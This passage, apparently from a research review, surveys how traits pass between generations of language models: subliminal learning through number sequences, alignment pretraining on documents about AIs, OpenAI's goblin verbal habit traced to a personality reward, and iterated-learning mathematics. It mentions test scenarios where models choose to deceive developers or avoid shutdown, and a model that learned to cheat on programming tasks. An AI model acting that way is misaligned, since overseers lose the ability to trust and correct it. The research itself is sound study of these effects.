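where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains 64,000. Full finetuning trains all 16 million.

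Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences at different LoRA ranks. Trait transfer rose with rank and then fell. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. None of the three transferred with full finetuning. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning depends on using adapters.

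The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same prompt, and in 12.9% when the test used none. The default prompt begins by identifying the model as Qwen. Turning the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Training had tied the preference to a word that appeared in every example, so a test with a different prompt could easily miss it.

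Subliminal learning does not require adapters in every setting. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that it works in the digit experiment with full finetuning and plain gradient descent. But a digit classifier may be a poor guide to language models. Blank and colleagues argue that a student language model learns a fixed addition to its activations that imitates the system prompt, and they found that a similar fixed addition could not explain the digit result.

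Feng and colleagues tested the claim on language models. They noticed that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and low-rank adapters need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the upside-down U disappeared and transfer declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Full finetuning also transferred the trait if the student had enough data.

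| Teacher's animal | Unique number sequences | What the student trained | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank-8 adapter | 62% |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank-128 adapter | 0% |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank-128 adapter with a penalty on large weights | 78% |
| Cat | 25,800 | Rank-1 adapter | 87% |
| Cat | 25,800 | All weights | 3% |
| Owl | 250,000 | Rank-256 adapter | 96% |
| Owl | 1,000,000 | All weights | 86% |

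Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the numbers either by memorising individual sequences or by making a simple general change that resembles the teacher's liking. A low rank, a penalty on large weights and a larger set of sequences all make memorising harder. Repeating the same sequences doesn't have the same effect. Even after 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students showed less of the liking than students trained for two passes over 25,800. If Feng and colleagues are right, developers who restrict how far finetuning can change a model, hoping to protect it, may make it more likely to pick up the teacher's liking.

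The comparison favours finding an effect, because Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly. A developer would more likely pick the rate at which the student best predicts new sequences. When the researchers did this, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

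The effect also appears in other experiments outside the range that Nief and colleagues reported. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Qwen3-VL students were trained on 100,000 sequences. Their log-probability for the teacher's trait rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 48 and 31. In a test by Feng and colleagues that used no number sequences, a teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. Students trained on those answers became better at counting letters than control students. This also happened with full finetuning, but the gain was only about half as large.

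The evidence therefore goes against the claim that subliminal learning occurs only with adapters. The claim that it is fragile has held up better, and Feng and colleagues don't challenge the finding about system prompts, since they tested students with the same default prompt as in training. Olmo 3's millions of finetuning examples should be enough for full finetuning to pass on a trait. But the examples came mostly from models with different starting weights from Olmo 3's, and traits have transferred only weakly through numbers between models that differ in this way.

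### When a related trait grows instead

A student can also acquire a different preference from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers a liking for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and then measured how the student's answers changed for all 30. For a teacher that loved $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they computed

$$SL(z,z')=\text{average over questions of }\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z')}{p_{\text{before}}(z')}.$$

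If the probability of answering "green" rose from 1% to 4%, the score for green would be $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The researchers calculated scores in 30 settings, covering five model families and data such as numbers, chemical symbols, maths solutions and Python code.

In 678 of the 900 cases, the student's score rose more for some other answer than for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's score for green more than for emerald. The favourite still gained the most in about 25% of cases, far more often than the 3% expected by chance with 30 candidates. The other answers that gained tended to resemble the favourite. In 508 cases, an answer from the same group, such as the same family of hues, gained more than the favourite.

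These differences emerged gradually. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's scores for four shades of red rose by similar amounts over the first 50 training steps. By the end of training, the score for red had risen by 10.89 and scarlet by 6.21, but vermilion by only 0.16. A developer who asked this student only about vermilion would conclude that nothing had transferred.

Real teachers have many preferences at once, and these can interfere with each other. Zhao and Zhong also trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred two colours. When the two colours affected the teacher's activations in opposite ways, the student's preference for one colour rose above the control student's and its preference for the other fell below it in 58% of cases, compared with 22% when the colours affected the activations in similar ways.

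To find out what determines which answers become more likely after training, the researchers recorded how the system prompt changed the teacher's activations just before it wrote numbers. They then added a fraction of that change to the untrained model while it answered questions about its favourites. The answers this made more likely tended to be the ones that training made more likely, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. Measures based on particular numbers that the model associates with a trait predicted the effects of training much less well. These results fit the account of Blank and colleagues, in which the student learns an internal change like the one the prompt produced in the teacher, but a correlation doesn't show that this change carries the trait.

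Changes across a series of models are harder to interpret when a trait transfers to related traits. If each generation's preference shifts towards a more common, related one, a test for the original preference will show a decline while the related preference grows.

### Web text about AI systems

A new model can learn how an AI behaves without training on an AI's answers, because the web contains research, news and fiction about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such text by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different versions of the same data. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens of selected material.

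The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they first removed documents about AI, using lists of terms that flagged about 9% of the web text. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus invented documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the total. Several existing language models wrote them, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots.

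The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Choosing at random would give a misalignment rate of 50%. The invented documents described situations similar to some of these scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
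|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% might mean only that the model had learned the right answers to those dilemmas, since it had been trained on nearly 3,000 documents about each one. The drop from 40% to 6% is better evidence of a general change. The documents about badly behaved AIs had no such general effect. But removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices in both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary web text already influences how a model predicts an AI will behave.

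Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary data made misaligned choices in 34% of the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The gap shrank from 36 points before assistant training to 25 points afterwards, so roughly 70% of it remained, though this figure is approximate because the system prompt had also changed.

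The harmful effect didn't last in the same way. After assistant training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that assistant training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it. But they report that some other ways of adding the harmful documents caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

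The helpful documents worked almost as well when they appeared only in the final 1% of base-model training. Finished assistants trained this way had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore try adding them without pretraining a new model from scratch.

Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained each version only once and don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The multiple-choice answers are also only stated preferences, which may differ from what a model would do in a long task. The experiment concerns safety-related choices, so it is weaker evidence about tastes and verbal habits. The models differed little on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as openness and extraversion.

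This experiment did not test whether descriptions of one model shape its successor, but the results make that plausible. If people write often enough about an assistant's fondness for a certain metaphor, a later model may learn that assistants use it. This could happen even if the developer kept all of the earlier model's text out of the training data, and even if the descriptions exaggerated the habit.

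## A documented case: creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and on 29 April 2026 the company published an account of how its staff traced the habit. The staff had to work back from the habit to its cause, whereas the researchers in the experiments with cats and owls had planted the trait themselves. The account follows commercial models over several releases, which small experiments can't do. But OpenAI was investigating its own products, and outsiders can check only parts of what it found.

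### Three increases in six months

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began to check the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

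An increase of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, which can still be very few if the word is rare. If "goblin" had appeared in 4 of every 100,000 answers, it would now appear in 11. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time. A few months later, its staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, which led to a second investigation. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, used the words even more often.

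These counts come from live conversations, so they also depend on what users write. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the same week as OpenAI's account, told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins, and the creatures then appeared in every other reply. Some of the later mentions may therefore come from users who already knew the joke and were playing along.

The trend has some independent confirmation. According to the forum post, Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in successive GPT models and said the phenomenon was real. The data support the claim that the pattern existed outside OpenAI's own products, but they don't show what caused it.

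### Two-thirds of the goblins from one personality

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful and wise mentor, and told the model to undercut pretension through playful language. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.4's habit, it found that this personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions. The ratio of mentions per response is therefore

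$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78.$$

Suppose 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions of goblins. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 would contain 100, or about 1 per 1,000.

OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against the idea that the models were picking up a fashion from the internet, because a fashion should have appeared more evenly. But the ratio doesn't measure the effect of training, because the prompt itself invites whimsical language and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. To separate these influences, OpenAI would have had to ask the model the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt, then repeat the comparison with a model from before the habit appeared.

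### The reward behind the habit

Because the words became more common from release to release, OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Comparing responses within a task rules out the possibility that creature words are linked to high scores only because some topics invite both.

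One reward signal stood out in the audit. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality, and it scored responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure measures how consistent the bias was across datasets, not how large it was. The audit must have covered at least 21 datasets to produce that percentage, with creature words ahead in 16. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favor creature words about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even if the audit was that small, although the investigators singled out this reward because it looked suspicious, which makes an extreme result somewhat less surprising.

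The audit also doesn't show whether the words themselves raised the scores. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the response again, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues edited single features into and out of answers. The distinction makes little difference to training, because reinforcement learning makes every word in a high-scoring response more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the score.

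### From one personality to the rest

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

A proportional increase is compatible with a large remaining gap. Let $g$ stand for a general readiness to mention goblins and $k_c$ for how strongly a particular prompt $c$ invites them, so that the rate of mentions is

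$$r_c = k_c\,g.$$

If training doubles $g$, a rate of 8% under the Nerdy prompt becomes 16%, and a rate of 0.1% elsewhere becomes 0.2%. Most uses of "goblin" would still come from the Nerdy personality, even though the rate had doubled everywhere. If training instead changes only $k_c$ for the Nerdy prompt, the rate elsewhere stays at 0.1%.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour. Another reward that slightly favoured creature words could have produced a similar pattern. Ruling this out would require a second training run without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI does not describe one.

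Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread in small open models. They collected answers that all mentioned a goblin and finetuned models to imitate them under various system prompts, including the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. Models trained under that sentence mentioned goblins mostly when given the same prompt. The share of answers that mentioned a goblin was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than the average under other prompts.

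The result changed when the default assistant had already acquired the habit. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on the goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained it again with a system prompt that described a character. The table gives averages over three such prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Answers with a goblin under the character prompt | Answers with a goblin under other prompts |
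|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the character prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the character prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Part of the last figure comes from the first round, which had already spread goblins across prompts. The second round added 21.6 points under prompts it had not used, whereas the same training on a fresh model left the rate under those prompts at 0.4%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all of a model's characters share parts of the default one. In their account, training a character close to the default changes those shared parts, so the new behaviour also appears under other prompts.

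OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position by GPT-5.4, since creature words had already become more common in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose because the goblin experiments used imitation rather than rewards. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A behaviour learned from rewards under one prompt can therefore spread to others, though an expert programmer is probably closer to the default assistant than an unapologetic nerd is.

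### How rewarded answers became training data

Rewards can explain how a habit grows within one model's training. OpenAI also describes a five-step loop through which the habit could reinforce itself, with answers a model writes during reinforcement learning later serving as examples for supervised finetuning.

| Step | Published evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A reward favours a playful style | OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward for this purpose |
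| Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word | The reward scored such answers higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Developers use answers written by the model for supervised finetuning | A search of GPT-5.5's finetuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" |
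| The finetuned model uses the word more readily | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality |

The evidence is weakest for the last two steps. Finding many mentions of goblins in the finetuning data doesn't show where they came from, since a large collection of conversations will contain some requests for fantasy stories. OpenAI found that the model also overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but judged that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how many of the goblin examples came from answers that the Nerdy reward had favoured.

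The increase in GPT-5.5 has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned the habit from examples that earlier models had written, as the loop implies. But its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the same biased reward may have reinforced the habit directly, even without those examples. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by training GPT-5.5 again without the creature examples, and once more without the reward. Without such runs, the case shows that the habit spread across contexts and grew across releases, but not how much the reuse of model-written text contributed.

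### The remedies and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. Based on the earlier shares, the overall rate would have fallen by about 66% if the answers of former Nerdy users had become like everyone else's. But removing the personality's prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the drop is little evidence of whether the underlying habit had weakened.

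For future training, OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creature words and filtered out data that contained them, to address the cause. The filter catches only the words on its list. If the models had learned a broader preference for whimsical metaphors, the filter could leave that preference in place. Similarly, students of a teacher model that preferred emerald sometimes shifted towards green instead.

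GPT-5.5 came too early for these measures. When OpenAI's employees tested it in Codex, they immediately noticed its fondness for goblins, and the company added an instruction to the system prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Users found the instruction within days of the release, and OpenAI published its explanation soon afterwards. The explanation included a command that removes the ban. The ban did not cover every product built on the model. Gizmodo describes chat logs from Barron Roth, a Google employee, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" in several messages in one day.

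Before OpenAI's explanation appeared, people outside the company had suggested that human raters might love goblins, or that heavy training on code had taught the models to talk about cursed behaviour as programmers do. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested for the habit directly by putting short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.5 never chose "goblin" and answered "garden" nine times. GPT-5.2, an earlier model, chose "goblin" eight times. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times with no system prompt, and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt that restricts talk of them.

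The author took these results as evidence against an origin in human feedback, but conceded the point in an added note after OpenAI published its account. The test was unlikely to detect the habit. Most of the questions allowed only a one-word answer, which is too short for a metaphor. Even if goblins appeared in 1% of ordinary answers, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$).

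The answers show that the habit is a weak form of preference. GPT-5.5 favoured goblins in its metaphors, but it didn't name them as a favourite or consistently approve of them. Nothing in the case suggests that it would choose a task because goblins were involved. A verbal habit is also unusually easy to trace because a developer can search answers and training data for the word, which isn't possible with a preference for abstract questions.

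Zhao and colleagues propose a way to stop a habit from leaving the personality for which a developer intended it. While training the model under one prompt, they penalise changes in how it answers without a system prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary finetuning loss, $f_0$ is the model before training, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, and $s_0$ is the default setting with no added prompt. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $f_\theta$'s answers to a question $x$ have moved from $f_0$'s. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on goblin answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the model mentioned goblins in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to 4.5%, while the rate under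 the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%. The penalty preserves whatever the default assistant did before training, so it would also preserve an existing habit of mentioning goblins.

### Evidence from later models

OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, whose behaviour could show whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what developers, researchers and users had published about such habits up to 1 October 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. In September, OpenAI published a note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that deals with stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unimportant detail. It illustrates the improvements with selected pairs of answers, which don't show how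 often any habit occurs. User reports on GPT-6 Astra include some praise for its prose and a complaint that its dense wording takes more effort to read.

A fair comparison would need to account for whether the creature words are necessary. Wu and colleagues recommend recording how often an expression occurs and, separately, how often it is unnecessary where it occurs. A count alone would not distinguish a model that writes a good story about goblins from one that puts them into an explanation of a software bug. They also advise recording the exact model and the time of each test, because a developer can replace the model behind an unchanged name, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026, three days after launch.

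## When repeated training should strengthen a trait

OpenAI's account of the creature words left open how much of their increase in GPT-5.5 came from reusing older models' answers, and how much from a reward that kept favouring the same words. These are examples of two forces, copying and selection, that can act in any series of models. In copying, a new model learns from its predecessor's unfiltered outputs. In selection, a rater, a judge model or a developer chooses which of those outputs it learns from. Simple mathematics shows when each should make a trait grow, and how far.

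### Copying and the learner's prior

Researchers who study how language evolves were studying copying long before language models existed. In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns a language from examples, then produces new examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out which languages such a chain eventually produces.

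Their learners start with a prior, which gives a probability $P(h)$ to every possible language $h$. After seeing examples $d$, a learner updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a language, whatever the reason it needs that much. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is what the starting weights and training method make easy to learn, such as the leanings towards "Love" or "Freedom" that reward models inherit.

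The outcome depends on how the learner chooses a language. If it draws one at random according to the updated probabilities, then over many generations the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. This happens because the first learner's examples enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. The number of examples affects only how quickly the chain converges.

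The same reasoning applies to a trait. Suppose that an answer either opens with a compliment or doesn't, and that each model infers the rate of compliments from 90 of its predecessor's answers. Its prior is a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has the same effect as having already seen ten answers, one of them with a compliment. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied iterated learning of frequencies with priors of this family. If the predecessor's rate is $p$, the new model's expected rate is

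$$p'=\frac{1+90p}{100}.$$

Each generation closes a tenth of the gap between the trait's rate and the prior's average of 10%. A rate of 60% falls to 55%, then to 50.5%, and reaches about 27% after ten generations. A rate that starts below the average rises instead, for example from 2% to 2.8% and then to 3.5%. A developer comparing the first two generations in that example would find 40% more compliments and might fear that the increase would compound, but copying alone would not take the expected rate above 10%.

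These are averages, and the rate in a single series would keep changing from one generation to the next. After many generations, the models' rates follow the Beta(1,9) distribution, in which the chance of a rate above $x$ is $(1-x)^9$. About 13% of the models would therefore have a rate above 20% by chance alone.

A learner can also pick the most likely hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. The Beta(1,9) prior peaks at zero, and for a learner that sees $k$ compliments in 90 answers, the most likely rate is $k/98$. The expected rate shrinks by about 8% in every generation until the trait disappears. With the same prior, learners that draw at random would have kept the rate at 10% on average.

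Picking the likeliest hypothesis can also turn a slight leaning into a near-universal one. In an example that Griffiths and Kalish analyse, there are two languages, the prior gives the first a probability of 60%, and each learner sees one example. Learners that sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time. For learners that pick the likeliest language, the share is

$$\frac{s+(1-s)\varepsilon}{s+2(1-s)\varepsilon},$$

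where $s$ is the share of situations in which the two languages agree and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of errors in speaking. With $s=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the first language's share is 95%. An example that fits both languages equally well always leads these learners to the one they already favour. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, so a prior of 51% would also lead to 95%. A strong tendency at the end of a chain is therefore poor evidence of a strong bias in the learners. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, drew the same lesson about features that human languages share.

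Experiments on people are consistent with this. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two studies in which adults learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation in the language gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can count as picking the most likely hypothesis. However, the trained model then samples its answers. Their results also assume that all learners share the same prior and that each learns only from the one before it. A developer who switches to a new base model changes the prior, and so changes the level the trait moves towards.

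More data also weakens the prior's influence. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that for any discrete class of languages, training each generation slightly longer than the last is enough to keep the language from being lost. The rate of a trait is continuous, so preserving it requires the amount of training to grow faster. If the number of answers in the compliment example doubled every generation, a trait that started at 60% would settle near 50%.

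### Selection by a judge

Now suppose the new model copies perfectly, but a judge first sorts the answers in a way that multiplies the odds of the trait by $w$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $w=1.5$, a rate of 2% becomes 3% after one round, about 13% after five and 54% after ten. Under the equation, the rate keeps rising toward 100%. The first round adds only one percentage point, which a test could easily miss.

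When a judge picks the better of two answers and only one has the trait, let $q$ be the chance that the judge picks that one. The share of winners with the trait is $p^2+2p(1-p)q$, which is close to $2qp$ while the trait is rare, so $w$ is about $2q$. The commercial chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, which gives a $w$ of 1.5 to 1.7. Juzek and Ward's raters preferred the abstracts with more AI-typical words 52.4% of the time, which gives a $w$ of about 1.05. At that strength, a trait would need about 80 rounds to grow from 2% to 50%, compared with about ten at 1.5. Reinforcement learning can select much more strongly than a choice between two answers.

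### The two forces together

In a real series, the judge's selection and the learner's prior can work against each other. Let $\pi$ be the prior's average rate, and let $L$ be the fraction of the gap to it that copying closes in each generation. In the compliment example, $L$ was 0.1. If the judge sorts the answers first and the new model then learns from them,

$$p'=(1-L)\,\frac{wp}{1-p+wp}+L\pi .$$

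While the trait is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so each generation multiplies the rate by about $(1-L)w$ and adds a small amount, $L\pi$. If the prior is low, a rare trait therefore compounds when $(1-L)w$ is greater than about 1. The table starts every series at 2% and sets the prior's average at 1%.

| Gap closed by copying ($L$) | Judge's effect on the odds ($w$) | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Eventually |
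|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (no selection) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 13% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

In the third row, $(1-L)w$ is 1.35, so the trait compounds, though more slowly than with perfect copying, and levels off at 70%. In the last row, $(1-L)w$ is 0.945, so the trait does not compound. Each generation loses slightly more of the trait than the judge adds, and the trait's frequency settles where the prior makes up the difference, at about $L\pi/(1-0.945)$, or 1.8%. That is nearly twice what it would be without the weak judge.

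Earlier work also combined the two forces. Griffiths and Kalish discuss an equation for the spread of languages in which each language has a fitness, a measure of how readily its speakers produce new speakers. The model above is a version of that equation with separate generations, two types of answer, and the judge's preference in place of fitness.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real model. The calculation keeps $L$ and $w$ constant, although developers change judges, data and base models between releases. It also treats each trait as independent of all others, and starts every generation from the same weights rather than from its predecessor's. Because it follows averages, it leaves out random variation. For example, a trait found in 2% of answers has a 16% chance of being absent from a sample of 90.

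### A theory of bias amplification in language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models and divides each generation into three phases. A new agent first learns from its predecessor's examples (imitation). It then carries out tasks whose results rule out some hypotheses (interaction). Finally, it uses the most likely remaining hypothesis to generate examples for the next agent (transmission).

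Their main result is that after enough generations, an agent puts nearly all its probability on a single hypothesis $h^*$, which is a peak of the shared prior $P_0(h)$ among the hypotheses that survive the interaction phase. If "concise answers" has a prior probability of 0.5, "long answers" 0.3 and "rhyming answers" 0.2, and the tasks rule out concise answers, the series should end with long ones. The peak may be local, so the series can get stuck on a hypothesis that is more probable under the prior than its neighbours but not the most probable overall.

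The proof requires that all agents share one prior, update by Bayes' rule and pick the most likely hypothesis. The interaction phase must keep or discard each hypothesis outright, and each agent must learn from enough examples. But Ren and colleagues acknowledge that with too many examples, the prior hardly affects any one generation and the change becomes very slow. For a developer with millions of examples, the change could take far more releases than anyone will make.

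The result is also narrower than its name suggests, because the predicted amplification applies to what the prior favours, not to whatever the first model happened to do. A habit that a developer introduced against the prior should fade unless the interaction phase preserves it.

The researchers first tested the theory on models that learned only from examples in their prompts, with their weights fixed. In one task, a model had to work out which of five objects switch on a light. Over the generations, its probabilities concentrated almost entirely on one of the 243 possible rules. The researchers then renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made rules with the screen off seem more likely. When the examples gave only weak evidence, this planted bias came to dominate under five of six versions of the prompt.

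In another task, a model invented acronyms from its own previous ones. The researchers started one series with 20 acronyms, four of them common words. By the end, about 94% of the new ones were common words. When the researchers passed on only uncommon acronyms, the share was 25%. The results were noisy, and a series that began with two common words reached only 44% without this filter.

In their test with changing weights, they used DPO to train Llama 2 7B on prompts from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations. In each round, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the researchers used the top and bottom responses as a DPO pair. Average response length rose well above that of both the starting model and a version trained by ordinary RLHF, and so did the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the responses to the starting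 model's. When the researchers told the ranking model that it was "laconic" and preferred concise answers, response length grew more slowly and the responses stayed about as helpful. A stronger demand for brevity made them clearly less helpful.

Ren and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theory, but the prior may not be the main cause. The judge preferred long answers, so selection could have produced the same growth. Giving the judge a new instruction slowed the growth, which supports this explanation. The test doesn't separate the two causes, since both would make answers longer. Each "generation" was also one update of the same weights within a single training run, so the experiment resembles continued training of one model more than a series of fresh releases.

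### Model collapse and human data

Copying can also change a model by chance. An expression that appears in 1% of answers has a 40% chance of being absent from a sample of 90 answers. If it is absent, a learner whose prior gives it no weight would never produce it again. Common expressions are much less likely to be lost. Over many generations, rare outputs vanish and the rest become more alike, a process known as model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, credit Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, with documenting it in models trained on their own outputs.

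Biologists call such random change in gene frequencies "genetic drift", and Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, connected it mathematically to chains of Bayesian learners. If nothing favours or opposes a trait, chance alone can make it universal, and a trait found in 60% of answers has a 60% chance of eventually appearing in all of them. But this takes a number of generations comparable to the number of training examples in each generation, so drift can't explain why a common trait rises quickly in a series of models trained on millions of examples.

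Developers often sample from a model at a temperature below 1, which can speed up the loss of variety by making likely tokens even more likely. If a trait depends on a single choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.8 raises its odds to the power of 1.25. With otherwise perfect copying, a trait at 60% would reach 98% after ten generations, while one at 40% would fall to 2%. The outcome depends only on which option was more common at the start, and no judge or prior is involved.

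Guo and colleagues used this temperature when they trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the models' own text for ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next started from the original base model, so only text passed forward. The researchers measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise might have been only a clean-up of messy data, so they also tried starting with artificially regular text. Compositionality still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

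They also tried keeping only 70% of the passages in each generation. Choosing the passages at random did not sustain compositionality, but choosing those that scored best on question answering, consistency and summarization did. Compositionality is a feature of language, not a preference, but measurements of preferences could mislead in the same way. Because compositionality rose and then fell, a developer who stopped measuring after three generations would have predicted the wrong direction.

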